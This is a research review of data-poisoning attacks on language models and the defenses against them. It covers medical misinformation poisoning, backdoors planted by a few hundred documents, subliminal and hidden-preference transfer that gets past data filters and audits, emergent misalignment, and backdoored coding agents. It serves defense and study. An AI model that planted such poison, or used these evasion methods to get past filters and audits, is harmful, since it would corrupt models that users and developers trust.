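In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a large public collection of training text. They added fake medical articles written by GPT-3.5 and trained language models on the result. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) made a model more likely to repeat medical errors. According to a passage from the paper quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this meant replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, which increased harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that more heavily poisoned models also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects that the fake articles didn't cover.

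The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the standard benchmarks for medical language models. Those benchmarks contain thousands of exam questions from across medicine, while the fake articles focused on about ten terms in each field. A few extra wrong answers would probably have little effect on the score. Most of the questions are also multiple-choice, whereas the researchers found the harm by reading passages the models wrote freely.

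Alber and colleagues also tried to repair the poisoned models. They instructed one to follow evidence-based medicine and gave it a relevant research abstract with each prompt. They trained another on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of this significantly reduced the harmful content. However, these models had not been trained to follow instructions, so better prompts might help more with an ordinary chatbot.

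### Matching statements to a knowledge graph

A biomedical knowledge graph stores facts as triplets of two concepts and the relation between them, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache". Alber and colleagues used one to screen their models' output, not the training data. This screening can block a false statement, but it doesn't fix the poisoned model that produced it.

According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, the screen uses GPT-4 to extract the medical statements in a passage and write each one as a triplet. An embedding model converts phrases into lists of numbers that are close together when the phrases have similar meanings. The screen uses these numbers to find the nearest concepts and relation in the graph, so "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". If the graph doesn't contain the matched triplet, the program treats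 the statement as false.

Negative statements need special treatment because the graph contains almost none. "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" is true, but its closest equivalent in the graph's format, "aspirin, may treat, hemorrhagic stroke", is missing from the graph. The program detects the "not" and reverses the verdict, so the statement passes.

The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful passages with a precision of 80.3%, which gives an F1 score of 85.7%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that describes the study, gives the precision as 81.3%. That can't be right, because it would make the F1 score 86.3%, not 85.7%. The supplement gives 81.3% as the detection rate for single statements.

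These scores overstate the screen's performance because most of the test passages were harmful. The supplement also gives an accuracy of 78.1%, and the four figures are consistent only if about 71% of the passages were harmful and the screen flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. Flagging every passage would have produced an F1 score of about 83%. If only one passage in a hundred were harmful, the screen's precision would fall below 2%. It would also discard more than half of the sound medical text if used on training data.

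Most of the errors probably arise when GPT-4 turns prose into triplets or when a true statement is missing from the graph, rather than in the lookup itself. When the researchers skipped the extraction step and tested triplets taken from the graph, along with scrambled versions of them, the F1 score was 99.3%. The graph, BIOS, has 416,302 triplets, which is far from all of medicine. The method did worse with a second graph, recognizing only about 11% of true statements, because that graph consists mostly of synonyms. For example, it has no path from appendicitis to appendectomy.

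The researchers also tried logical rules, such as a rule that a drug can't both treat a condition and be contraindicated for it. These raised the F1 score for single statements from 80.4% to 80.5%, but the researchers left them out of the final version because someone would have to write a rule for every pair of conflicting relations.

### Poisoning the reference

An algorithm compiled the BIOS graph from papers and abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research that also supplies much of the medical text in The Pile. A fake paper in PubMed could therefore enter both the training data and the BIOS graph, and its false statements would then match the reference used to check them.

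Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, measured how easily a fake paper can corrupt a graph of this kind. They built one from 3,818,528 papers and used it to rank drugs by their apparent relevance to a disease. For 71.3% of the drugs they tested, adding one fake abstract written with the help of a language model moved the drug from the top 1,000 into the top ten for the chosen disease.

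Corrupting a lookup could be even easier, because a lookup checks only whether a triplet is present. In another test, the researchers added one doctored abstract for each of 2,000 drug-disease pairs that had no link. Each of the four fact-extraction programs they tried created a false link for at least 30% of the pairs.

Strictly filtering suspicious links out of the graph weakened the attack considerably, but it also removed many real links and made the graph less useful. A detector that used GPT-4 to read the abstracts missed 78.2% of the fakes at its strict setting. Graphs built from peer-reviewed papers resisted the attack better than graphs of the same size built from preprints, and larger graphs resisted it better than smaller ones. Rare and new drugs were the most vulnerable, probably because few genuine papers mention them. Requiring several independent papers for each link would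 stop a single fake from adding a link, but it would also exclude many true findings about those drugs.

### Backdoors from a few hundred documents

Checking text against a reference, even a perfect one, can't detect poison that makes no factual claim. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch with a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on far more clean text.

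Whether the backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. It worked in models of every size tested with 250 documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned finished models, training them further on a smaller dataset. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well a backdoor worked.

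A filter could probably recognize gibberish, because a language model assigns it an extremely low probability. But the researchers also planted a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German, and German text is normal in a web collection. Again, the number of poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor worked.

Filtering is difficult because so few of the documents are poisoned. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean ones were about as long, the largest model's 260 billion training tokens would be about 155 million documents. A check with a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% would then flag about 155,000 clean documents to find at most 250 poisoned ones.

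Removing 60% of the poisoned documents would have stopped the attack in these experiments, because only 100 of the 250 would have remained. However, an attacker who expects a filter can plant more. If the filter catches 90% of them, the attacker needs about 2,500 documents instead of 250, which is still a tiny fraction of a web collection.

Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted this early survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and they describe earlier evidence as inconclusive. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison was spread through the data.

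### True statements that change a model

Sometimes every training example is true or harmless on its own, and only the pattern across the dataset changes the model. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 names from an 1838 book about American birds. All the names were genuine but had gone out of use. The model began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) adds that the discovery was an accident and that the researchers had at first overlooked that the names were archaic.

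A fact-checker with a good reference would approve all of those names. They would also approve another of Betley's datasets, which consists of facts about Hitler and leads a model trained on it to adopt his persona.

In a related experiment, fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. A program that scans code for security holes would give both datasets the same result, although only one of them makes the model broadly misaligned.

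### Preferences hidden in numbers

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that has no apparent connection to that trait. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 by giving a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and having it continue lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers also began to prefer owls.

Almost any list of numbers is an acceptable answer to a request for more numbers, so a checker can test only the format. It can reject a list that contains words, or one that contains four-digit numbers when the prompt specifies three digits, but all the poisoned examples that remain meet the format requirements.

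At first the effect seemed largely confined to related models. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) note in *Phantom Transfer* that Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, acquired almost none of the trait when trained on data from GPT-4o. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A trait corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activations, and the numbers the model generates carry a faint trace of that direction. Two variants of OLMo-3 shared enough structure for one variant's direction to help predict the numbers that the other produced, but models from different families did not.

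Later work makes this limit less reassuring. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that preferences passed between Pythia models that had started from different random weights and read their training data in a different order, and also between Pythia models of different sizes. When the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of just its chosen words, the effect extended to other model families with compatible ways of dividing text into tokens.

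The effect also depends on how the student is trained. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices instead of the whole model, and to tokens that appear in both the training prompts and the test prompts. When the only shared tokens were the standard markers that format a chat, removing them removed the effect. But LoRA can't be the whole explanation, because Clarke and colleagues found that a student also learned a hidden trait when they trained all of its weights. In most of those runs, however, the trait disappeared with further training.

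### Filters that knew what to look for

*Phantom Transfer*, which first appeared in February 2026, tested whether hidden preferences can survive in ordinary training data. The researchers instructed a teacher model to favor Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom while it wrote short answers to general requests. They then removed any answer that referred to the favored subject. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief. For example, one answer written under the instruction to favor the United Kingdom was a correct conversion of 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit.

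The preference passed from teacher to student in nearly every pair of models the researchers tried, including one with Google's Gemma-3 as the teacher and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the student. They measured it by asking the student in 50 different ways to name its favorite leader, country or religion. Models trained on clean short answers almost never named the target.

Draganov and colleagues then tried 11 defenses that work on the data alone. These included a filter that looks for unusual word frequencies, a language-model judge, and the spectral and clustering filters already described for images. In the strictest tests, the defender had far more information than any real defender would have. The judge received a full description of the attack and its target. The word filter could compare the poisoned dataset with a clean version of it. One classifier had been trained on poisoned examples for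 the same four targets.

None of the word filters or judges flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples. They flagged between 3.6% and 7.8% of clean examples, so a flag was almost no evidence of whether an example was poisoned. The filters did catch every example of a standard backdoor that used a conspicuous trigger word, and the informed judge caught every example in Betley's Hitler dataset.

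The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after each defense. One of the 11 defenses, randomly removing a tenth of the data, serves as the baseline.

| Target | Random removal | Judge told about the attack | Every answer paraphrased | Classifier trained on the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Joseph Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
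| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

Paraphrasing had a larger effect than Draganov and colleagues suggest when they call it marginal. When another model rewrote every answer, the average rate fell from about 60% to about 33% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 57% to 39% for the full GPT-4.1. Paraphrasing didn't make any of these models safe, however, and GPT-4.1 mini's rate rose when the target was the United Kingdom. The classifier stopped the attack completely for Stalin but not for the other targets. In a test with five categories, it had identified the right one only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

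Some of these failures are less surprising because most of the datasets were fully poisoned. In those datasets, spectral and clustering filters had no clean majority to compare the poisoned examples with. Removing 6% of such a dataset also leaves only poisoned examples for training the student.

Success also depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, success depended on the number of poisoned examples instead. The difference is probably that their poison taught the model to respond to a trigger phrase. Clean text almost never contains that phrase, so it does not train the model to unlearn the response. A slight preference in ordinary answers, however, competes with every clean answer in the dataset. This method is therefore unlikely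 to work for a stranger who plants a few hundred web pages, but it might work for a contractor who supplies a large part of a fine-tuning dataset.

In one test, the attack worked with only half of the 50,000 examples poisoned. Those examples taught the student to favor Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan, and neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing removed this backdoor.

### What a constraint could be

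The temperature conversion has one right answer regardless of the writer's opinion of Britain, but a request for a film recommendation has thousands of acceptable answers. One answer in the pro-Catholic dataset recommended *Silence*, a film about Jesuit missionaries, which is a good recommendation. The informed judge flagged it, but rejecting every answer like this would remove a lot of ordinary text.

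Draganov and colleagues found that the preference passed mainly through open-ended requests. A model trained on 5,000 of the most open-ended requests named the target more than half the time, compared with less than a fifth of the time for a model trained on moderately open-ended ones. So the poison was strongest where a correctness check has the least to test.

A constraint could instead apply to the whole dataset. A thousand film recommendations that lean slightly toward Catholic subjects might be evidence of bias even though a single one is not, if someone knows how an unbiased writer would have answered the same requests. The word filter used a clean dataset as that baseline, but only to pick out single examples. Comparing whole datasets is closer to the statistical test of Esfandiari and colleagues. Draganov and colleagues recommend auditing whole datasets but didn't test such an audit.

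Instead of inspecting the examples, a defender could fine-tune a model on a suspicious batch and see how it behaves. This would have revealed the preferences in *Phantom Transfer*, but Clarke and colleagues found poison that this test misses. They had a model that always answers in German write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists for other users to the training data, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

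In the poisoned lists, the name "Michael" and the task of continuing a list always occur together, so the student can't learn from these lists which one goes with German, just as a plant's balances can't distinguish two meters that have the same score. The student mostly associates German with the task, which doesn't come up in conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the name, so they lead the student to associate German with the name instead.

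Clarke and colleagues capture this in a simple regression model. The share L of the teacher's trait that the student shows in a conversation with Michael is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q n꜀))

where nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, n꜀ the number of clean ones, and q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the tendency of training to resist associating the trait with the task and with the name. For illustration, the researchers set a to 50 and c to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to about 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated, q is 0 and they have no effect.

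The experiments mostly support this. Replacing the clean lists with general instructions kept the German answers at zero. Clean data that resembled the poison also strengthened it in other settings. With archaic bird names tied to Michael, the share of answers in a 19th-century style rose from at most 10% to 72%, although Clarke and colleagues admit that the model judging the style was lenient. They tested two small language models and a tiny image classifier, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown. But the effect means that a defender can't establish that a batch is safe by testing it alone and has to test it together with the data it will join.

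### Learning only what the sources share

Narang and colleagues apply redundancy to whole datasets instead of single examples. When a company buys data for the same task from several suppliers, the useful skill should appear in every supplier's data, while a hidden preference or an accidental quirk should appear in only one or two. The method trains a separate model on each supplier's data, has the models write new answers together, and trains a fresh model on those answers.

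The models agree on each answer one token at a time. In the simplest version, a token's score is the lowest probability that any of the models gives it:

s(v) = minᵢ πᵢ(v)

where πᵢ(v) is the probability that model i gives to token v. The scores are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose that one model has picked up a preference for pandas and another for eagles. Asked for a favorite animal, the first gives "panda" 50%, "eagle" 10% and "dog" 40%, and the second gives 10%, 50% and 40%. Averaging would leave "panda" and "eagle" at 30% each. The minimum gives scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, so after rescaling "dog" has 67% and the others have 17% each.

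The researchers tested the method on preferences hidden in numbers, using a version that changes the original model only where all the new models have moved in the same direction. The final model ended its answers with a joke, as intended, in 86% of cases. It named pandas and eagles only 0.55 percentage points more often than the original model.

In another test, four datasets all taught a model to recognize what a user wants, and up to three of them also contained bad medical advice. Even with three bad datasets, the final model gave bad advice in only 2.5–5.0% of its answers to medical questions, because the method changed the model only where all four datasets supported the change. Under this rule, a single dataset that doesn't teach a useful skill can also keep the model from learning it. Requiring the support of only three datasets solves that problem, but three bad datasets are then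 enough to change the model, and bad advice rose to 45% of answers (36 of 80).

The method doesn't need to recognize poisoned text, which is a great advantage when filters can't detect it. It needs sources that are actually independent, and the researchers built their own. They point out that sources can agree on a wrong answer, and that one attacker could pose as several suppliers. They didn't test the method against suppliers who know the rule and tailor their data to evade it.

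Other defenses change the training itself. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a small set of directions in a model's activations that carry the broad misbehavior. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. The defender has to find those directions first, so this works only for kinds of misbehavior they have anticipated. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that ordinary adjustments, such as changing the training settings or adding regularization, generally can't stop a trait from spreading without also weakening what the model was supposed to learn, although training only the last three layers sometimes could.

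### Questioning the trained model

An audit of the finished model may still find poison that every check on the data missed. Draganov and colleagues used three kinds of audit on Gemma-3 models that they had trained to favor Reagan. In the first, an automated tool called Petri had one language model question the model being audited and another judge the conversation. Petri's scores for the poisoned model differed little from those for a clean one.

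Asking the model about its preferences worked much better. The judge concluded that something was wrong in every evaluation of the poisoned model, but also in 30% of the evaluations of the clean model, so a single positive result would not be strong evidence of poisoning. The questions, such as what the model's favorite thing is, were also close to those the researchers had used to measure the attack. An auditor who doesn't expect a hidden preference might not think to ask them. Having the model complete sentences such as "My loyalty is to" gave mixed results.

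Both methods did substantially worse on models with a backdoor, because an auditor has to find the trigger or something close to it, and how close depends on the backdoor. The backdoor that linked Reagan to Catholicism also responded, more weakly, to prompts about the United States. In an experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the trigger was an instruction that asked the model only to pass a grading script. The model gave misaligned answers 15.7% of the time with that instruction and 9.5% of the time with a similar one it had never seen, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted were more specific. The model usually behaved normally when a phrase merely resembled the trigger, so an auditor could try a very similar phrase without detecting the backdoor.

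## Checks used in working data pipelines

Many companies retrain their models on fresh data daily or weekly, which leaves no time for experts to audit each batch by hand. They rely on automatic checks that run before training starts. Most look for errors caused by broken software, and a few guard against tampering.

### Checking each new batch

In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) describe an influential early system from Google. They argue that errors in the input data can cancel out any gain from better training methods, so engineers should look after their data as carefully as their algorithms. Their system compares every batch of data with a schema, which lists each field's type, the values it may take and how often it may be missing.

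Suppose a shop trains a model on its orders. The schema for that data might require that the price is a positive number, the country is one of 40 codes and at least 95% of records have a postal code. Engineers can also write rules that relate fields, such as that a delivery can't come before its order and that the total must equal price times quantity plus shipping. This last rule is a balance like those in a chemical plant, but the numbers contain no measurement noise, so even a one-cent discrepancy indicates a mistake.

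The typical fault comes from a code change. For example, a programmer rewrites a function so that a failed price lookup returns −1 instead of an error message. The training software accepts −1 as an ordinary number, so training continues and the model gets worse without any visible failure. A range check on prices stops the batch before training begins.

Validation can also compare the training data with the data a model receives in use. The Google Play team found that several features in its training data were always missing from the live data. Fixing the mismatch raised the app install rate on the store's main page by 2%.

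Sometimes every record is valid but the mix has changed. With millions of records, a standard significance test would flag almost every batch, because even trivial differences are statistically significant. Google's system instead measures the largest change in the share of any one value:

d = max |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ is the share of records with value i in one batch and qᵢ the share in another. If orders from Germany rise from 5% to 12% and no other country's share changes by more, d is 0.07. Engineers can understand that number and decide how large a change should raise an alarm.

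Writing a schema for hundreds of fields is tedious, so newer tools draft one. *Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* presents Amazon's software, which profiles a large dataset, suggests constraints, and can set alarm thresholds from past measurements. Because the profile may include existing faults, someone who understands the data needs to review the suggestions. For example, if some prices are already −1, the suggested range will allow −1.

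These checks offer little protection against poisoning. An attacker who adds 250 documents to a collection of 10 million changes the share of any value by at most 0.0025 percentage points, far too little to raise an alarm. Each document can also have the right fields, type and length.

### Comparing a file with the version someone reviewed

File hashes can detect tampering that a schema misses. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing a single pixel of a picture changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. A dataset's curator publishes the code for each file. Anyone who later downloads a file recalculates its code and discards the file if the two codes differ.

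This check would stop an attack that LAION-400M was open to, in which someone buys expired domains from a dataset's list of web addresses and serves different pictures from them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the person downloading the dataset see different data.

In all ten datasets studied, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images for less than $60 a year. Even new datasets were vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and some of its domains expired during that time, so on the day of its release in August 2022, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of 0.1% of its images, or about 750,000.

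This attack affects only people who download the dataset after an attacker buys the expired domains. To count such downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests without serving any pictures. They found more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy of LAION-400M and kept the original captions. Models trained on such copies misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time.

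### Harmless changes and missing hashes

Websites also resize, crop or compress their pictures for ordinary reasons, and any of these changes alters the hash. Carlini and colleagues had an original copy of CC3M from 2018 and downloaded the dataset again in 2023. Of the 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Enforcing the hashes would have discarded 62% of the available pictures, nearly all of them probably harmless.

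A perceptual hash gives similar codes to pictures that look alike, so a check based on it would keep most resized pictures. But an attacker can alter a picture in ways that affect a model and still match the perceptual hash. Similarly, checks on power grid readings have to tolerate some noise, which leaves room for false readings.

After Carlini and colleagues told the curators about the problem, six datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, began publishing SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added optional hash checking to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. However, three large datasets released after the first version of their paper did not include hashes.

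Publishing hashes doesn't help if nobody checks them. Two older collections of face photographs, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download programs for each collection could verify them.

### A valid hash for bad data

A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since someone calculated the hash, so the mislabeled skin photographs in Fitzpatrick17k would pass a hash check. A picture's hash also doesn't cover its caption unless the curator includes the caption in the calculation.

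A hash can only reveal changes made after it was computed. Nobody saved the original image files of LAION-400M, so its hashes presumably come from a later download. If an attacker had replaced a picture before that download, the replacement would pass the hash check and the original would fail it.

Wikipedia's snapshots have the same weakness. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but many language models are trained on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia releases twice a month. A false statement that is online when Wikipedia copies the article stays in that snapshot, even if an editor removes it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who timed edits well could have altered 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot, although Wikipedia's limits on editing would probably have prevented anything on that scale. Everyone who downloaded the snapshot would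 have received the same altered text with a valid hash.

Wikipedia could give editors time to correct vandalism by delaying the release of each snapshot. By one estimate, editors revert about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so holding a snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections would remove most of the vandalism that a five-minute delay would miss. These percentages cover only edits that somebody eventually reverted, so they don't show how many false statements went unnoticed.

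### Records of where data came from

Pipelines can check data against its provenance, the record of where it came from and who has changed it. Someone who writes a poisoned document controls every word of it, but usually not the recipient's log of when it arrived and which account sent it. If a batch of medical records supposedly comes from 40 hospitals but the log shows that one new account uploaded all of it, the log is inconsistent with the claimed origin, even if every record looks normal.

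In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand recommend recording where data came from in a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite. They also recommend that anyone who revises the data sign the new version. Investigators who find one poisoned example can then use the ledger to trace its source and remove everything else that came from there.

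A signature can be genuine even when the content is malicious. In June 2026, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, attackers hijacked a publisher's release credentials and issued malicious versions of 32 software packages, with signatures meant to prove the packages' integrity. A signed dataset would have the same weakness if someone stole the curator's credentials.

General web crawls are harder to protect because no curator reviewed an original version whose hash could be compared with later copies. For these, the agencies suggest checking that sources agree, for example by accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to alter many sites. But websites often copy from one another, so a pair found on many sites may have come from only one. The rule would also discard every picture that appears on only one site, including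 most personal photographs.

### Official advice and the experimental evidence

The agencies advise curators to publish hashes, and advise anyone who downloads the data to discard files whose hashes don't match. Vassilev and colleagues also consider verifying downloads a basic safeguard. This advice is sound because a hash check works just as well against an attacker who knows about it.

Experiments cast doubt on some of the agencies' other advice. The agencies recommend using anomaly detection to remove poisoned examples, but Koh, Steinhardt and Liang showed that poison designed with such filters in mind can get past them. They also suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data and the model "forgets" the poison, but extra clean data did little against the trigger-phrase backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted.

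The agencies also say that gradual changes in a model's data or performance probably reflect ordinary drift, while abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. An attacker who knows this can change the data gradually, as Kravchik and colleagues did in their water-treatment experiments. Abrupt changes can also occur without an attack, as when Melbourne's pedestrian numbers fell during the pandemic.

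The agencies acknowledge that nobody can yet prescribe a precise method for filtering web-scale data, and they call such filtering "a best-effort endeavor". They ask the companies that build large models to describe their filters and provide evidence, such as test results, that the filters work. That evidence would be much more useful if the tests included attackers who knew how the filter worked. The agencies advise organizations that can't properly examine web-crawled data not to use it until better safeguards exist.

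### Demonstrations and real incidents

Nearly all the evidence of harm from poisoned training data comes from researchers who planted the poison themselves. To check whether someone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset, Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed owners and whose pictures had changed since the dataset's release. In CC3M, they found one such domain by comparing how the pictures looked, and its new owner was serving advertisements. They found two more by comparing exact hashes, but those registrations had only lapsed briefly and the pictures had been saved in a different form.

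In LAION-400M, 183 million pictures had changed by August 2022. The researchers examined a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains that hosted them and found nothing malicious. This suggests malicious changes were uncommon, but it doesn't rule out a small attack. The search also covered only two datasets and one method of attack.

In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues described in *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, how poisoned datasets and poisoned models could make coding agents run an attacker's commands. Coding agents are language models that edit files and run programs on a user's computer, so a backdoor in one can do more than produce bad text. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in such models, and the backdoors worked up to 96.2% of the time in laboratory tests.

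Those tests assume that the attacker trains the model and publishes it for others to download. A company that adopts the model never receives the poisoned data, so its data checks can't help. It would have to audit the finished model or get reliable information about how the publisher trained it. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports on a separate Microsoft demonstration that plants a backdoor by editing a model's weights, without poisoned data. Microsoft said it had not yet seen anyone use that technique outside the laboratory.

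Poison in ordinary web text can also plant a backdoor in a coding agent. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments on models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text with up to 0.1% poison. The backdoors survived later stages of training that used only clean data and taught the models to use a command line. This partly answers a question that Souly and colleagues left open, but at the highest rate the models trained on about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as in Souly's 250 documents.

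### What false alarms cost

When attacks are rare and involve few documents, a filter can flag far more clean documents than poisoned ones. Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents in a collection of 10 million, and a filter catches 95% of poisoned documents but wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It flags about 237 poisoned documents and 100,000 clean ones, so only about 0.24% of the flagged documents are poisoned. The filter would still flag about 100,000 documents if nobody had attacked the collection.

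Discarding everything the filter flags would remove only 1% of the collection and leave about 13 poisoned documents. That is too few to plant the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested, but an attacker who expects the filter can plant more documents. False alarms also don't fall evenly across a collection. If 50,000 of the documents are in a rare language, the filter could delete nearly all of them as unusual and still have an overall false-alarm rate of 1%. Carlini and colleagues cite a warning that careless filtering can erase the experiences of marginalized groups.

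Reviewing the flagged documents by hand would keep the good ones from being discarded. At two minutes per document, this would take one person about 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. That is about 14 hours for each poisoned document found, assuming the reviewer recognizes it. A large company could afford this for one collection of 10 million documents. Souly's largest model would have been trained on roughly 155 million documents. The same filter would flag about 1.5 million of them, and one person would need nearly 30 years to review those.

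A second filter can reduce the review work if it makes different mistakes from the first. If its error rates are the same and its mistakes are independent, about 226 poisoned documents and 1,000 clean ones are flagged by both. Precision rises to 18%, and a reviewer could check these documents in about a week. If both filters wrongly flag the same unusual documents, however, the second helps very little.

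Knowing where each document came from can also shorten the search. Suppose all 250 poisoned documents come from one website with 300 pages. The filter would flag about 79% of that site's pages, compared with about 1% elsewhere, so a reviewer who ranked websites by their share of flagged pages would find the site almost immediately. An attacker could avoid this by putting one document on each of 250 websites, which takes more effort, although expired domains are cheap to buy.
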